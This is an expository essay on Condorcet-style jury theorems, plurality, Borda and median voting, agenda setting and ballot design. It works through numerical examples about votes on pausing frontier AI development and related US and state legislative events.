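*Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora 2024) models elections with a similar structure. In some states of the world one option is clearly correct, in others voters disagree about which is better, and nobody knows which state they are in. Whether voters share an interest in pausing AI likewise depends on facts they are unsure about. The patient and the worker share that interest if a catastrophe is almost certain without a pause, but they probably don't if the risk is small.

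People can also mean different things by survival. In Bostrom's simplest model, it includes the chance of living another 1,400 years. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström replies as a 58-year-old who is worried about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent". A 58-year-old who mainly wants to reach 65 in good health has a reason to avoid even a small risk from AI over the next seven years, while one who wants to live as long as possible may accept a much larger risk for the chance of gaining centuries.

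## Plurality voting among many options

Condorcet's theorem covers choices between two options. People who want the same thing from AI policy usually have more than two ways to pursue it, such as a treaty, a licensing scheme, a short national pause or no new rules at all. Some philosophers thought the limit to two options seriously weakened the case for democracy based on the theorem. In reply, List and Goodin proved that a jury theorem also holds for plurality rule, under which the option with the most first-choice votes wins, even without a majority.

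### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a ballot has k options, exactly one of which is correct. The voters are independent, and all of them have the same probability of choosing any given option. Each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. List and Goodin proved two propositions about this case:

1. The correct option is more likely than any other option to win.
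2. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the correct option wins tends to 1.

List and Goodin prove that the correct option is the most likely winner by swapping the vote counts of two options. Suppose ten people vote, each with a probability of 0.4 of choosing the correct option, A, and 0.3 each of choosing B or C. B could win with five votes, against three for A and two for C. If we swap the counts for A and B, A wins with five votes and B gets three. Ten voters can produce each result in 10!/(5! × 3! × 2!) = 2,520 ways. But A's victory is (0.4/0.3)² ≈ 1.78 times as likely, because it replaces two votes that each have a probability of 0.3 with two that each have a probability of 0.4. Every victory for B has a counterpart in which A wins, and the counterpart is always more likely. A is therefore more likely to win than B, and the same argument works for C.

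The result about large electorates follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose each voter chooses A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.25. A's expected lead over B is 5 percentage points. With 51 voters, chance typically shifts that lead by 12 points, so B often wins. With 1,001 voters, chance typically shifts it by only 2.7 points, so B rarely wins.

This argument about large electorates applies whether or not A is correct. If voters are slightly more likely to choose a particular incorrect option than any other, that option is almost certain to win when there are many voters.

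### Why competence can fall below one half

In the example above, each voter is wrong with probability 0.6. A large electorate with that error rate would almost certainly make the wrong decision in a vote between two options. With three options, it almost certainly makes the right one under plurality rule, because the mistaken voters split between B and C, and A only has to beat each of them separately.

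If voters spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options, each voter's probability of choosing the correct one only needs to be above 1/k, where k is the number of options. With ten options, a probability of 0.11 is enough, because each wrong option then has a probability of just under 0.1.

For the same reason, adding wrong options can make the correct one more likely to win. If 51 voters each pick the correct option with probability 0.51 and there is one wrong option, the correct one wins with probability 0.557. With two wrong options, picked with probabilities 0.25 and 0.24, it wins with probability 0.972. The correct option gets about 26 votes on average in both cases, but the more popular wrong option averages about 13 votes in the second case, compared with 25 for the only wrong option in the first.

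List and Goodin calculated how quickly plurality rule becomes reliable. The correct option's probability comes first in each row.

| Probability of a vote for each option | 11 voters | 51 voters | 301 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.834 | 0.965 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.407 | 0.489 |
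| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.980 | almost 1 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.361 | 0.476 |

When voters are only slightly better than random, even a thousand of them are more likely to choose a wrong option than the correct one. If each voter has a 0.34 probability of choosing the correct option and a 0.33 probability of choosing each of two wrong ones, the correct option wins with a probability of about 0.8 among 10,000 voters and more than 0.999 among 100,000. List and Goodin reasonably conclude that an electorate the size of a city would be reliable. A citizens' assembly of a hundred people would be too small.

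Eleven voters with these probabilities do worse together than one of them would alone, because List and Goodin count a tie as a failure, and small groups often tie when they have three options.

A plurality result can also be evidence about which option is correct. Suppose 100 people vote on three options, each with a probability of 0.4 of choosing the correct one and 0.3 of choosing each of the other two, and the votes split 40, 35 and 25. If all three options were equally plausible beforehand, the winner has a 0.80 probability of being correct, the runner-up 0.19 and the last option 0.01.

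### Voting rules that use more information

A plurality ballot records only each voter's first choice, which can leave out a lot. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives an example with 21 voters in which three options receive 8, 7 and 6 first choices. The option with 6 would beat each of the others by 13 to 8 in a head-to-head vote, because 14 of the other 15 voters rank it second. If voters are more often right than wrong when they compare two options, this option is probably the best, even though it comes last under plurality rule.

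List and Goodin compared plurality rule with four rules that ask voters to rank all the options:

- Condorcet's method chooses the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes.
- The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking and chooses the highest total.
- The Hare system repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices.
- The Coombs system repeatedly removes the option with the most last places.

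To compare the voting rules, List and Goodin had to turn the probability of each first choice into a probability of each ranking. They imagined each voter drawing a first choice from an urn, removing all the balls for that option and then drawing again. Suppose the first-choice probabilities are 0.40 for the correct option, A, and 0.30 each for B and C. A voter who draws B first then puts A second with probability 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. Counting all possible rankings, each voter ranks A above any given rival with probability 0.57, although the probability of putting A first is only 0.40. The table gives the probability that each rule picks the correct option as the only winner.

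| Rule | 11 voters | 51 voters | 71 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.419 | 0.666 | 0.726 |
| Condorcet | 0.514 | 0.740 | 0.802 |
| Borda | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Hare | 0.527 | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Coombs | 0.539 | 0.755 | 0.815 |

List and Goodin also print a figure of 0.775 for Coombs with 51 voters, but this must be a mistake, because they give each of the two wrong options a 0.119 probability of winning, and the three probabilities would add up to more than 1. With the lower figure, Borda does best for 51 voters.

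They conclude that the choice of rule makes little difference to a large electorate's chance of being right, so people can choose a rule for other reasons, such as fairness or simplicity. The choice matters more for a committee of 51, where plurality and Borda differ by 9 percentage points. With 1,001 voters, plurality rule would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so another rule could barely improve on it.

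Condorcet's method may also produce no winner. In another of Young's examples, 60 voters compare three ways to reduce crime. They prefer more police to longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to training for former prisoners by 42 to 18, and training to more police by 35 to 25. These majorities form a cycle in which every policy loses to another. Young chooses the ranking that, if correct, would make these votes most likely. With three options, that means ignoring the narrowest majority, so longer sentences come first, then training, then police.

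Cycles should be rare in large electorates if voters lean even slightly towards the correct option in the way List and Goodin assume. But List also proved that a large electorate is almost certain to produce a cycle if voters' probabilities of preferring one option to another themselves form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank a treaty above licensing and licensing above no rules, a third rank licensing first and the treaty last, and a third rank no rules first and licensing last. Two-thirds prefer the treaty to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to no rules, and two-thirds prefer no rules to the treaty. One of these options might still be correct, but two-thirds of the voters would then be wrong about how it compares with one of its rivals.

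### When Borda's method is better than Condorcet's

Condorcet argued that an option that beats all the others head to head is the one most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that this depends on how competent the voters are. Condorcet's winner is the most likely to be best if voters are nearly always right when comparing two options, but the winner under Borda's method is the most likely to be best if they are right only slightly more than half the time.

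Condorcet's example against Borda, his rival in the French Academy of Sciences, shows why. Eighty-one voters rank three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter is therefore Condorcet's winner. But the Borda count adds up each candidate's votes in the head-to-head contests, so Paul wins it by 109 (40 + 69) to 101 (41 + 60). Condorcet thought this absurd because Jack should be irrelevant to a choice between Peter and Paul.

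If all six rankings of the three candidates were equally likely beforehand, and each voter is right about any pair with probability 0.51, then Paul is the best candidate with probability 0.50 and Peter with probability 0.48. When voters are such poor judges, Peter's one-vote majority over Paul is almost no evidence that he is better, and Paul's larger victory over Jack is better evidence of quality. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, Jack is almost certainly the worst, so the size of each victory over him no longer matters. Peter is then the best with probability 0.6 and Paul with probability 0.4. The two are equally likely to be best when each voter is right with probability of about 0.515.

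List and Goodin question this calculation's assumption that a voter's judgments about different pairs are independent. Someone who thinks Peter is better than Paul and Paul is better than Jack is unlikely to conclude that Jack is better than Peter. The result still makes it hard to recommend a single voting rule for AI policy. Borda may be better when voters know little about the options, but Young also shows that adding three weak options to a ballot can reverse Borda's ranking of the strongest three, a weakness Condorcet's method doesn't have.

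### Three versions of a pause

The rules perform about equally well in List and Goodin's calculations partly because the options in the urn model are unrelated. In AI policy, several options are often versions of the same proposal. Suppose a ballot offers "no pause" and three versions of a pause: one lasting a year, one lasting ten years, and one lasting until scientists agree it is safe to continue. The ten-year version is correct. Each voter chooses "no pause" with probability 0.34 and each version of the pause with probability 0.22.

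A single voter chooses the correct option 22 per cent of the time. With 51 voters, "no pause" wins about 70 per cent of the time and the correct option wins less than 10 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the chance that anything other than "no pause" wins is less than one in a million. A larger electorate is less likely to choose correctly because voters are more likely to choose "no pause" than the correct option, which violates the condition in List and Goodin's theorem.

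If the same people vote on "some pause or none", 66 per cent choose "some pause". This answer is correct in the sense that the best policy is some kind of pause. A majority vote among 51 such people selects it with probability about 0.99. No voter has learned anything or changed their mind, but the supporters of a pause no longer split their votes.

Rankings can also prevent this kind of vote splitting. The urn would not show this benefit, because it implies that someone whose first choice is a one-year pause is more likely to put "no pause" second than to put a ten-year pause second. Real supporters of a pause would probably rank all three versions above "no pause". Each version would then beat "no pause" by 66 to 34, and none of the four ranking methods would choose "no pause". These methods could also choose the correct version if voters leaned slightly towards it. Suppose 24 per cent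 of voters put it first, 21 per cent put each of the other two versions first, and voters otherwise rank the three versions at random. In a large enough electorate, all four methods would choose the correct version, while plurality rule would still choose "no pause", with 34 per cent.

Supporters of a pause might solve the problem themselves by agreeing to vote for the same version, but this works only if they choose the correct one. If they all vote for the most famous version and it is wrong, it still wins with 66 per cent of the vote, which looks like strong evidence that it is correct. List and Goodin leave strategic voting aside, but suggest that it might be a bigger problem with many options than with two.

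A vote on "some pause or none" has its own risk, since the wrong kind of pause might be worse than no pause. Suppose the correct version is worth 9 units more than "no pause" and each of the other two is worth 1 unit less. If the country votes for some pause and officials then pick a version at random, the expected gain is (9 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 2.3 units. If the other two versions are each worth 6 units less than "no pause", the expected result is (9 − 6 − 6)/3, a loss of 1 unit. Voters would then have answered the question correctly but made the country worse off on average, because the question left out the most important choice, which version to adopt.

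### The disjunction problem

Merging the three versions of a pause helps the electorate only if one of them is correct. If "no pause" is correct, merging them hurts, even with the same probabilities. "No pause" rightly wins the four-option ballot with 34 per cent, but on the two-option ballot 66 per cent of voters choose "some pause", so a large majority is almost certainly wrong.

David Estlund calls a difficulty of this kind the "disjunction problem". A disjunction is a claim of the form "A or B or C", and "some pause" is a disjunction of all the particular pauses a government could adopt. A voter who chooses "no pause" with probability 0.34 when it is correct does better than random guessing among four options (0.25), but worse than random guessing between "no pause" and "some pause" (0.5). A defender of democracy therefore can't just claim that citizens are better than random at judging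 AI policy. The claim may be true for one way of dividing the options and false for another, and the facts about AI don't determine which division to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this to the difficulty of recognising very specific truths. Its example is a panel of climate experts who vote on whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence may fit 2.2 or 2.5 degrees just as well, so most competent experts would vote no.

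Suppose citizens vote on whether the best length for a pause is exactly 27 months, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it is. If it is, each voter recognises this with probability 0.1, and if it isn't, each voter correctly says no with probability 0.99. Overall, a voter is right with probability 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97. Voters reach this high level of competence by nearly always saying no. A large electorate would be right 98 per cent of the time, but would almost never accept 27 months when it was the best length.

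Plurality voting can make specific truths easier to find because the correct answer competes with equally specific alternatives. If 27 months gets 4 per cent of the vote and every other length gets 3.5 per cent or less, 27 months will win in a large enough electorate. However, people like round numbers. If 10 per cent choose 24 months because it is two years, 24 months will win, and adding voters will make this more certain.

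### Lengths, thresholds and other ordered options

Plurality rule ignores the order of the possible lengths, so it treats a vote for 26 months as no closer to 27 than a vote for ten years. If there is a single best length, each voter could instead write down a number and officials could average them. The law of large numbers then works as a jury theorem. If the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average, their average gets closer to the best length as the group grows. For example, if the best pause is 24 months and individual estimates typically miss by 20 months, the average of 51 estimates typically misses by 2.8 months and the average of 1,001 by 0.6.

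As with people's reports of their gains and losses, a shared bias doesn't average out. If voters tend to overestimate the best length by six months, the average settles at 30 months. A few extreme answers can also skew the average. If 1 per cent of voters write "100 years" and the rest are correct on average, the group's answer rises by about a year.

Averaging is even harder for a limit on computing power. Suppose three voters propose limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the thresholds in the draft treaty, the European Union's AI Act and California's law respectively. The ordinary average is 3.7 × 10²⁵, but averaging the exponents gives 10²⁵. Estimates that are unbiased on one scale are generally biased on the other, so somebody has to choose a scale before the vote.

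The median, or middle answer, is 10²⁵ on both scales and is much less sensitive to extreme answers. In 1907 Francis Galton reported a competition at a cattle fair in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight. Galton pointed out that a majority of voters would reject any other estimate as too high or too low.

In *Democracy without Enlightenment*, the philosopher Michael Morreau (2020) proves a jury theorem for groups that grade things, such as committees that rate risks or research proposals, and take the median as the group's grade. The theorem requires voters' grades to be independent and to come from the same distribution. It also requires the voters' bias to be smaller than their probability of choosing exactly the right grade, where bias is the difference between the probability of grading too high and the probability of grading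 too low. Under these conditions, the median is increasingly likely to be correct as the group grows.

The condition arises because the median is too high only if at least half the voters grade too high. A large group avoids this if the probability of grading too high is below one half. Since the probabilities of grading too high, too low and correctly add up to 1, the probability of grading too high can exceed the probability of grading too low, but only by less than the probability of grading correctly. The same reasoning applies to medians that are too low.

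The theorem works for any ordered list, including lengths of a pause. Suppose two years is the correct length and voters have these probabilities:

| Length of pause | Probability of a vote |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Six months | 0.13 |
| One year | 0.20 |
| Two years (correct) | 0.10 |
| Five years | 0.20 |
| Ten years | 0.27 |

Voters choose a length that is too long with probability 0.47 and too short with probability 0.43. The difference between these, 0.04, is the bias, and it is less than the 0.10 probability of being correct. The median of 1,001 votes is therefore the correct length, two years, with a probability of about 0.97, although each voter is wrong nine times in ten. Under plurality rule, ten years would almost certainly win. The average would be about 50 months, more than twice the correct length.

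Morreau hopes that median grading could help poorly informed democracies make good decisions even where majority voting would fail. In a 2018 talk at the ILLC's *Computational Social Choice Seminar* in Amsterdam, Morreau suggested that 6,000 voters, the quorum of the ancient Athenian assembly, could be enough. This is plausible if their errors are balanced. If each voter has a 0.05 probability of being right and is otherwise equally likely to grade too high or too low, the median of 6,001 grades is correct with a probability of about 0.9999.

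But errors about pausing AI may not be balanced. If a frightening incident makes voters choose too long a pause with probability 0.55 and too short a pause with probability 0.35, the bias is 0.20, and a large electorate will choose five years instead of two. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that extreme values are easy to misjudge in one direction. If the correct answer is "no pause", every error is too long, so the median is correct in a large group only if more than half the voters are expected to choose "no pause". Morreau's condition is then as demanding as Condorcet's. The same is true if the correct answer is a permanent ban, because every error is too short. Median voting therefore helps least when one of the two most extreme positions in the debate is correct.

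Taking the median also requires options that can be ordered along a single line. Suppose voters split equally among a one-year pause with a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a five-year pause with a limit of 10²⁶, and a ten-year pause with a limit of 10²⁵. The median length is five years and the median limit is 10²⁵, a combination that no voter chose. It may be worse than all three options if the right limit depends on how long the pause lasts.

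### Errors that gather on one option

List and Goodin's theorem allows more than two options, but it still assumes that one option on a fixed list is correct. It also assumes that voters do not choose the same wrong option too often.

With many options, a small share of voters making the same mistake can change the result. Suppose there are five AI policies, and each voter has a 0.30 probability of choosing the correct one, 0.20 for each of three others and 0.10 for the last. List and Goodin calculate that the correct policy wins among 301 voters with probability 0.98. Suppose an advertising campaign then persuades 15 per cent of voters to choose one of the policies that had a probability of 0.20, whatever they would have chosen otherwise. The correct policy's probability falls to 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255, while the advertised policy's rises to 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.32. Among 1,001 voters, the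 advertised policy will almost certainly win, even though each voter is still more likely to choose the correct policy than by guessing, which would find it only 20 per cent of the time. In a very large electorate, persuading 10 per cent of voters would be enough.

Voters can influence each other without causing this problem. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule still yields the correct answer in a large population if the average covariance between voters (how much their votes move together) becomes small as the population grows. For example, if 10,000 people live in households of ten and everyone in a household votes the same way, the result is about as reliable as a vote of 1,000 independent people, and adding more households makes it more reliable. But if the whole country gets its information about AI from the same few sources,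 the average covariance may not shrink as the population grows.

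## Which options reach the vote

A jury theorem can show that voters are likely to choose the correct option from a list, but someone has to write the list first. A ballot on AI might offer two kinds of pause and leave out a licensing scheme that is better than both. Competent, independent and sincere voters could then still choose a poor policy.

### The best option on the list

Goodin and Spiekermann count an answer as correct if it is the best of the options on offer, so they can reply that a missing option doesn't prevent a jury theorem from applying. They accept that the problem of missing answers "cannot be fully dismissed", but think it is limited.

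Their reply does meet the theorem's requirement that one option be correct. If every policy has a value before the vote, then so does every policy on the ballot, and the one with the highest value is correct. But choosing the correct option may do little good. Suppose a ballot offers only two policies, shutting down every data centre, which would be 40 units worse than doing nothing, and repealing every safety rule, which would be 30 units worse. If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.6, they will almost certainly choose repeal, the correct option on this ballot. A coin toss would lose 35 units on average, so the voters' judgment improves the result by 5. If the ballot had also offered a licensing scheme 10 units better than doing nothing, and voters had chosen it, the result would have been 40 units better than repeal. In this example, the person who wrote the ballot therefore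 affected the outcome far more than the voters did.

Adding "do nothing" to the ballot would have prevented the loss. Most referendums include this option, because a "no" vote keeps the current policy. A competent majority is then unlikely to make things worse, but how much it can improve them still depends on the proposal.

The same policy can also be correct on one ballot and incorrect on another. A six-month pause might be better than no pause and worse than licensing. If the pause wins against no pause, a government can reasonably say that voters probably chose the better of the two, but not that they probably found the best policy on AI, because the ballot offered only those two options.

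### Searching for better options

Goodin and Spiekermann recognise that agendas are often incomplete, because people tend to search for new policies close to the ones they already know. They suggest having more groups, or more varied ones, search for options. Small groups or experts could then propose a short list for the whole electorate to vote on.

The philosopher Christopher Thompson points out in *Beyond Epistemic Democracy* (2011) that if both options on a ballot are mediocre, a mediocre option will win. Thompson models the search for policies by treating them as objects in different places. One might be in a think tank's report and another in the experience of a city that has already tried it. A group finds a policy if at least one member looks in the right place and recognises what is there.

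Adding people helps with both finding good policies and recognising them. In one of Thompson's simulations, searchers start at random points on a grid of 1,369 squares and each take 100 steps in random directions. Together, ten searchers visit 31 per cent of the squares, 50 visit 84 per cent and 100 visit 98 per cent. Now suppose each person who sees a good policy has a 5 per cent chance, independently of the others, of realising that it is good. The chance that all n people miss it is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one recognises it is 40 per cent with ten people and 92 per cent with 50.

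Finding the correct option is much easier for a group than voting for it, because a search needs only one person to succeed, while a majority vote needs more than half the group to be right. Thompson (2013) argues in *A general model of a group search procedure, applied to epistemic democracy* that the search for information gives a second reason, besides Condorcet's theorem, to include many people in political decisions.

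However, the searchers have to differ. If 50 legislators read only five reports between them, and everyone who reads the same report reacts in the same way, their chance of recognising the good policy falls from 92 per cent to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. A committee that hears only from AI companies could have this problem, and would probably find more options if some members also consulted nuclear inspectors, insurers and doctors. Too much separation can also be harmful. When Thompson stopped searchers from entering squares that others had visited, they blocked each other's way, and 100 of them covered only 63 per cent of the grid.

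A successful search for options can also make voters less competent, because it lengthens the list. Thompson considers the possibility that a voter is always some fixed number of times as likely to choose the correct option as any particular wrong one. If that number is two, a voter is right with probability 2/3 when there are two options, but only 2/26, or about 0.08, when there are 25. A group of 101 voters would almost always choose correctly from two options but less than 40 per cent of the time from 25. A group of 1,001 would still choose correctly from 25 options more than 99 per cent of the time.

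Thompson recommends that smaller groups hold several votes on shorter lists. For example, 101 people could divide the 25 options into five lists of five, vote on each list, and then vote on the five winners. If their judgments in each round are independent, the correct option has a probability of about 0.93 of winning both rounds. Each person votes six times, which is reasonable for a citizens' assembly but demanding for a whole country.

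These methods still depend on earlier choices. Thompson notes that a parliament has to decide which problem to discuss, and then agree on how to judge policies, before it looks for them. A parliament that treats AI as a question about jobs will search for different policies from one that treats it as a question about extinction. Thompson suggests searching and voting at these stages too, but somebody still has to organise the first search.

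### Take it or leave it

The person who writes the ballot may have their own preferences. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the political economists Romer and Rosenthal modelled an official, the "setter", who alone can make a proposal. Voters either accept it or get a fallback that the setter doesn't control. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who ask local voters to approve a budget and want it to be as large as possible. These officials may sincerely believe that the community needs the money.

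Suppose a safety agency wants the longest pause it can get. The typical voter wants four years, with as many people wanting a longer pause as a shorter one. If voters dislike a pause that is too long exactly as much as one that is too short by the same amount, the typical voter finds an eight-year pause as bad as no pause, since both are four years from the ideal. The agency can therefore win a majority for any pause up to about eight years if the alternative is no pause, which is twice what the typical voter wants.

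A better fallback reduces the agency's power. The limit also depends on how much voters dislike an excessive pause, as the last column shows.

| What happens if voters say no | Longest pause that passes if too long and too short are equally bad | Longest pause that passes if each extra year is twice as bad as each missing year |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 8 years | 6 years |
| One-year pause | 7 years | 5.5 years |
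| Two-year pause | 6 years | 5 years |
| Three-year pause | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| Four-year pause | 4 years | 4 years |

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if an official can impose some tax without their approval. The official can then no longer threaten to leave them with no public service. Likewise, a law that automatically started a three-year pause would protect voters from an agency that wanted an eight-year one.

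A setter who opposes a pause can use the same power. If a ten-year pause is already in force, the typical voter would prefer no pause, because their ideal of four years is closer to zero than to ten. The setter could therefore persuade voters to repeal the pause, although most of them want a pause of some length. If there is no pause yet, the setter can decline to propose one.

Some evidence for the model comes from Oregon, where voters had to approve many school budgets. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back on very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could keep at least the previous year's budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for high spending.

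This can happen even when voters make no mistakes. Suppose a four-year pause is best, and each year above or below that leaves voters 1 unit worse off. The agency proposes seven years, and voters correctly decide that this is better than no pause. They gain 1 unit, because their loss falls from 4 units to 3, but a four-year pause would have gained them 4. Making every voter more competent would only make the seven-year pause more certain to win.

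### The order of the votes

Legislatures often compare proposals one pair at a time, with the winner of each vote going on to face the next proposal. In the earlier cycle, a treaty beats licensing, licensing beats no new rules, and no new rules beats a treaty. If the first vote is between a treaty and licensing, the treaty wins and then loses to no new rules. If the chair saves licensing until last, licensing wins. In a three-option cycle like this one, the option that enters last wins.

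The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a chair can often use such cycles to reach any outcome if voters treat each vote as the last. Voters who think ahead are harder to manipulate, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) showed that thinking ahead may not protect them if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The paper's example has three voters and four unnamed policies. Here the voters are three equal groups of legislators, and the policies are about AI.

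| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Pause | No rules | Company pledges | Licensing |
| Group B | Company pledges | Licensing | Pause | No rules |
| Group C | Licensing | Pause | No rules | Company pledges |
| Chair, who does not vote | No rules | Company pledges | Licensing | Pause |

A pause is in force, and groups A, B and C have time for three votes. The chair, who wants no rules, first proposes licensing, which B and C prefer to the pause. The chair then proposes replacing licensing with company pledges, and A and B agree. Finally, A and C vote to replace the pledges with no rules, although all three groups would rather have kept the pause.

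The groups might try to avoid this by thinking ahead. If they reject licensing in the first vote, the pause stays in force with two votes left. The chair will use those votes to move from the pause to licensing and then to pledges. The first vote therefore decides whether they end with no rules or with pledges. Groups A and C prefer no rules, so licensing passes anyway. If the chair had to announce a fixed sequence of proposals in advance, voters who thought ahead could at least hold out for pledges.

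Ali and colleagues prove that a chair with enough rounds always gets their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition usually fails when the policies differ in only one or two ways, such as the length of a pause, but it nearly always holds in standard models where they differ in three or more. A chair could therefore gain power by combining the length of a pause with limits on computing power and export rules in one bill. Adding local spending projects to the bill can have the same effect. A deadline also helps the chair. Earlier research found that the chair has much less power if voters can keep reopening the decision indefinitely.

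Cycles may be rarer than these examples suggest. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle rises from about 6 per cent with three voters to about 9 per cent in a very large electorate. But List and Goodin showed that if voters lean even slightly towards a correct option, cycles become rare in large electorates. The exception is when voters' leanings themselves form a cycle, which List and Goodin think is less common in practice.

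Their result suggests that cycles are a bigger danger when voters have conflicting values or interests than when they are looking for the same correct answer. The result applies to large electorates, so it is less reassuring for a committee of 20. If the correct option beats every other option head to head, it will win whenever it is put to a vote, regardless of the order of the votes. The chair can still prevent it from winning by never proposing it.

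### What legislators have voted on

The best-known American vote on AI policy concerned a moratorium on regulating AI, not on AI itself. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. The Senate's version instead made federal broadband money depend on states not enforcing such laws. The Senate removed this provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

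The 99 senators who voted to remove the provision did not necessarily think states should regulate AI. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that the provision would fail. Senators who wanted national rules to replace state laws could not vote for that, because the only options were to keep the provision or delete it. The margin therefore shows very little about how senators would have ranked state rules, national rules and no rules.

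An agenda setter who loses one vote can often change the package or take the decision elsewhere. After the defeat, supporters of a moratorium tried to attach one to the annual defence bill later that year. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

State legislators have voted on frontier AI more directly. California passed a law on safety plans and incident reports in 2025, and New York passed a similar one. These votes were about how companies should manage the risks of building more capable models. Neither the state votes nor the Senate vote included the option of pausing AI development.

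In September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would put the question of a pause to Congress, but introducing a bill doesn't guarantee a vote. Party leaders and committee chairs largely decide which bills reach the floor. In the House, a majority of members can force a vote by signing a petition, though this rarely succeeds. If a bill fails without a vote, its failure doesn't show what legislators think of it, much less whether it is good policy.

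Citizens' assemblies can avoid part of this problem by writing their own proposals. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly selected people in Belgium drew up recommendations on AI for the European Union. If each member of such a panel has an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising a good policy that others have overlooked, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one member will recognise it. But a panel that can only make recommendations still depends on a government to put them to a binding vote.

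### Options that law and debate leave out

Competition law can remove an option before anyone votes on it. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

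Whatever the courts decide, the threat of a lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing a joint slowdown. A joint slowdown can be a good option even when slowing down alone is a bad one. Suppose each of two companies would gain 5 units if both slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone would lose 3 units to its rival. If the companies can't make an agreement, each board can choose only between slowing down alone and continuing. When its rival is unlikely to slow down, a board that votes to continue chooses correctly between those two options, although both companies would prefer an agreement. A government could make a joint slowdown possible by allowing companies to agree to one or by requiring them all to slow down.

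Public debate can also narrow the list of options without any legal restriction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a position they think the debate neglects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They therefore reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to the harm AI might cause.

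A ballot that offers only "pause" or "proceed" leaves out this proposal. Voting on resilience separately may not solve this, even though resilience is compatible with either answer, because the correct answer about a pause may depend on what happens with resilience. In the example of the ten-year pause, suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 60 units. Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 per cent then prevents an expected loss of 3 units, while the pause itself causes a loss of 1 unit, so the pause is correct, with a net gain of 2 units. Now suppose that a resilience programme would cut the risk to 4 per cent by itself, and that adding a pause would cut it only to 3 per cent. The pause then prevents an expected loss of 0.6 units, so it is a mistake, with a net loss of 0.4 units. Even voters who knew all these figures couldn't tell whether to support the pause without knowing whether the government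 would adopt the programme.

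## Correct on the evidence and correct in hindsight

People voting on whether to pause frontier AI development have to act on probabilities. Suppose a government pauses development because there seems to be a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and researchers later discover that the models were harmless. The government made a reasonable decision with the information it had, but it would have done better to proceed.

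An option is correct on the evidence if it is best given the information available when people decide. It is correct in hindsight if it is best given how the world is or turns out. Economists call these standards ex ante and ex post. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) draws a similar distinction between acts that are subjectively right, given what you have reason to believe, and acts that are objectively right, which you would choose if you knew all the morally relevant facts. Parfit thinks unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act, even in the subjective sense.

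### A slowdown that is never best in hindsight

Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a government has three options. One is a conditional slowdown, which lets companies continue only while their models pass safety tests. It sacrifices a little whether AI turns out to be dangerous or safe.

| Policy | Score if AI is dangerous | Score if AI is safe | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
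| Stop | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Proceed | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Conditional slowdown | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The slowdown is clearly correct on the evidence. But if AI is dangerous, stopping would have been better, and if it is safe, proceeding would have been better. The slowdown is therefore certain to be incorrect in hindsight, and everyone can know this before the vote.

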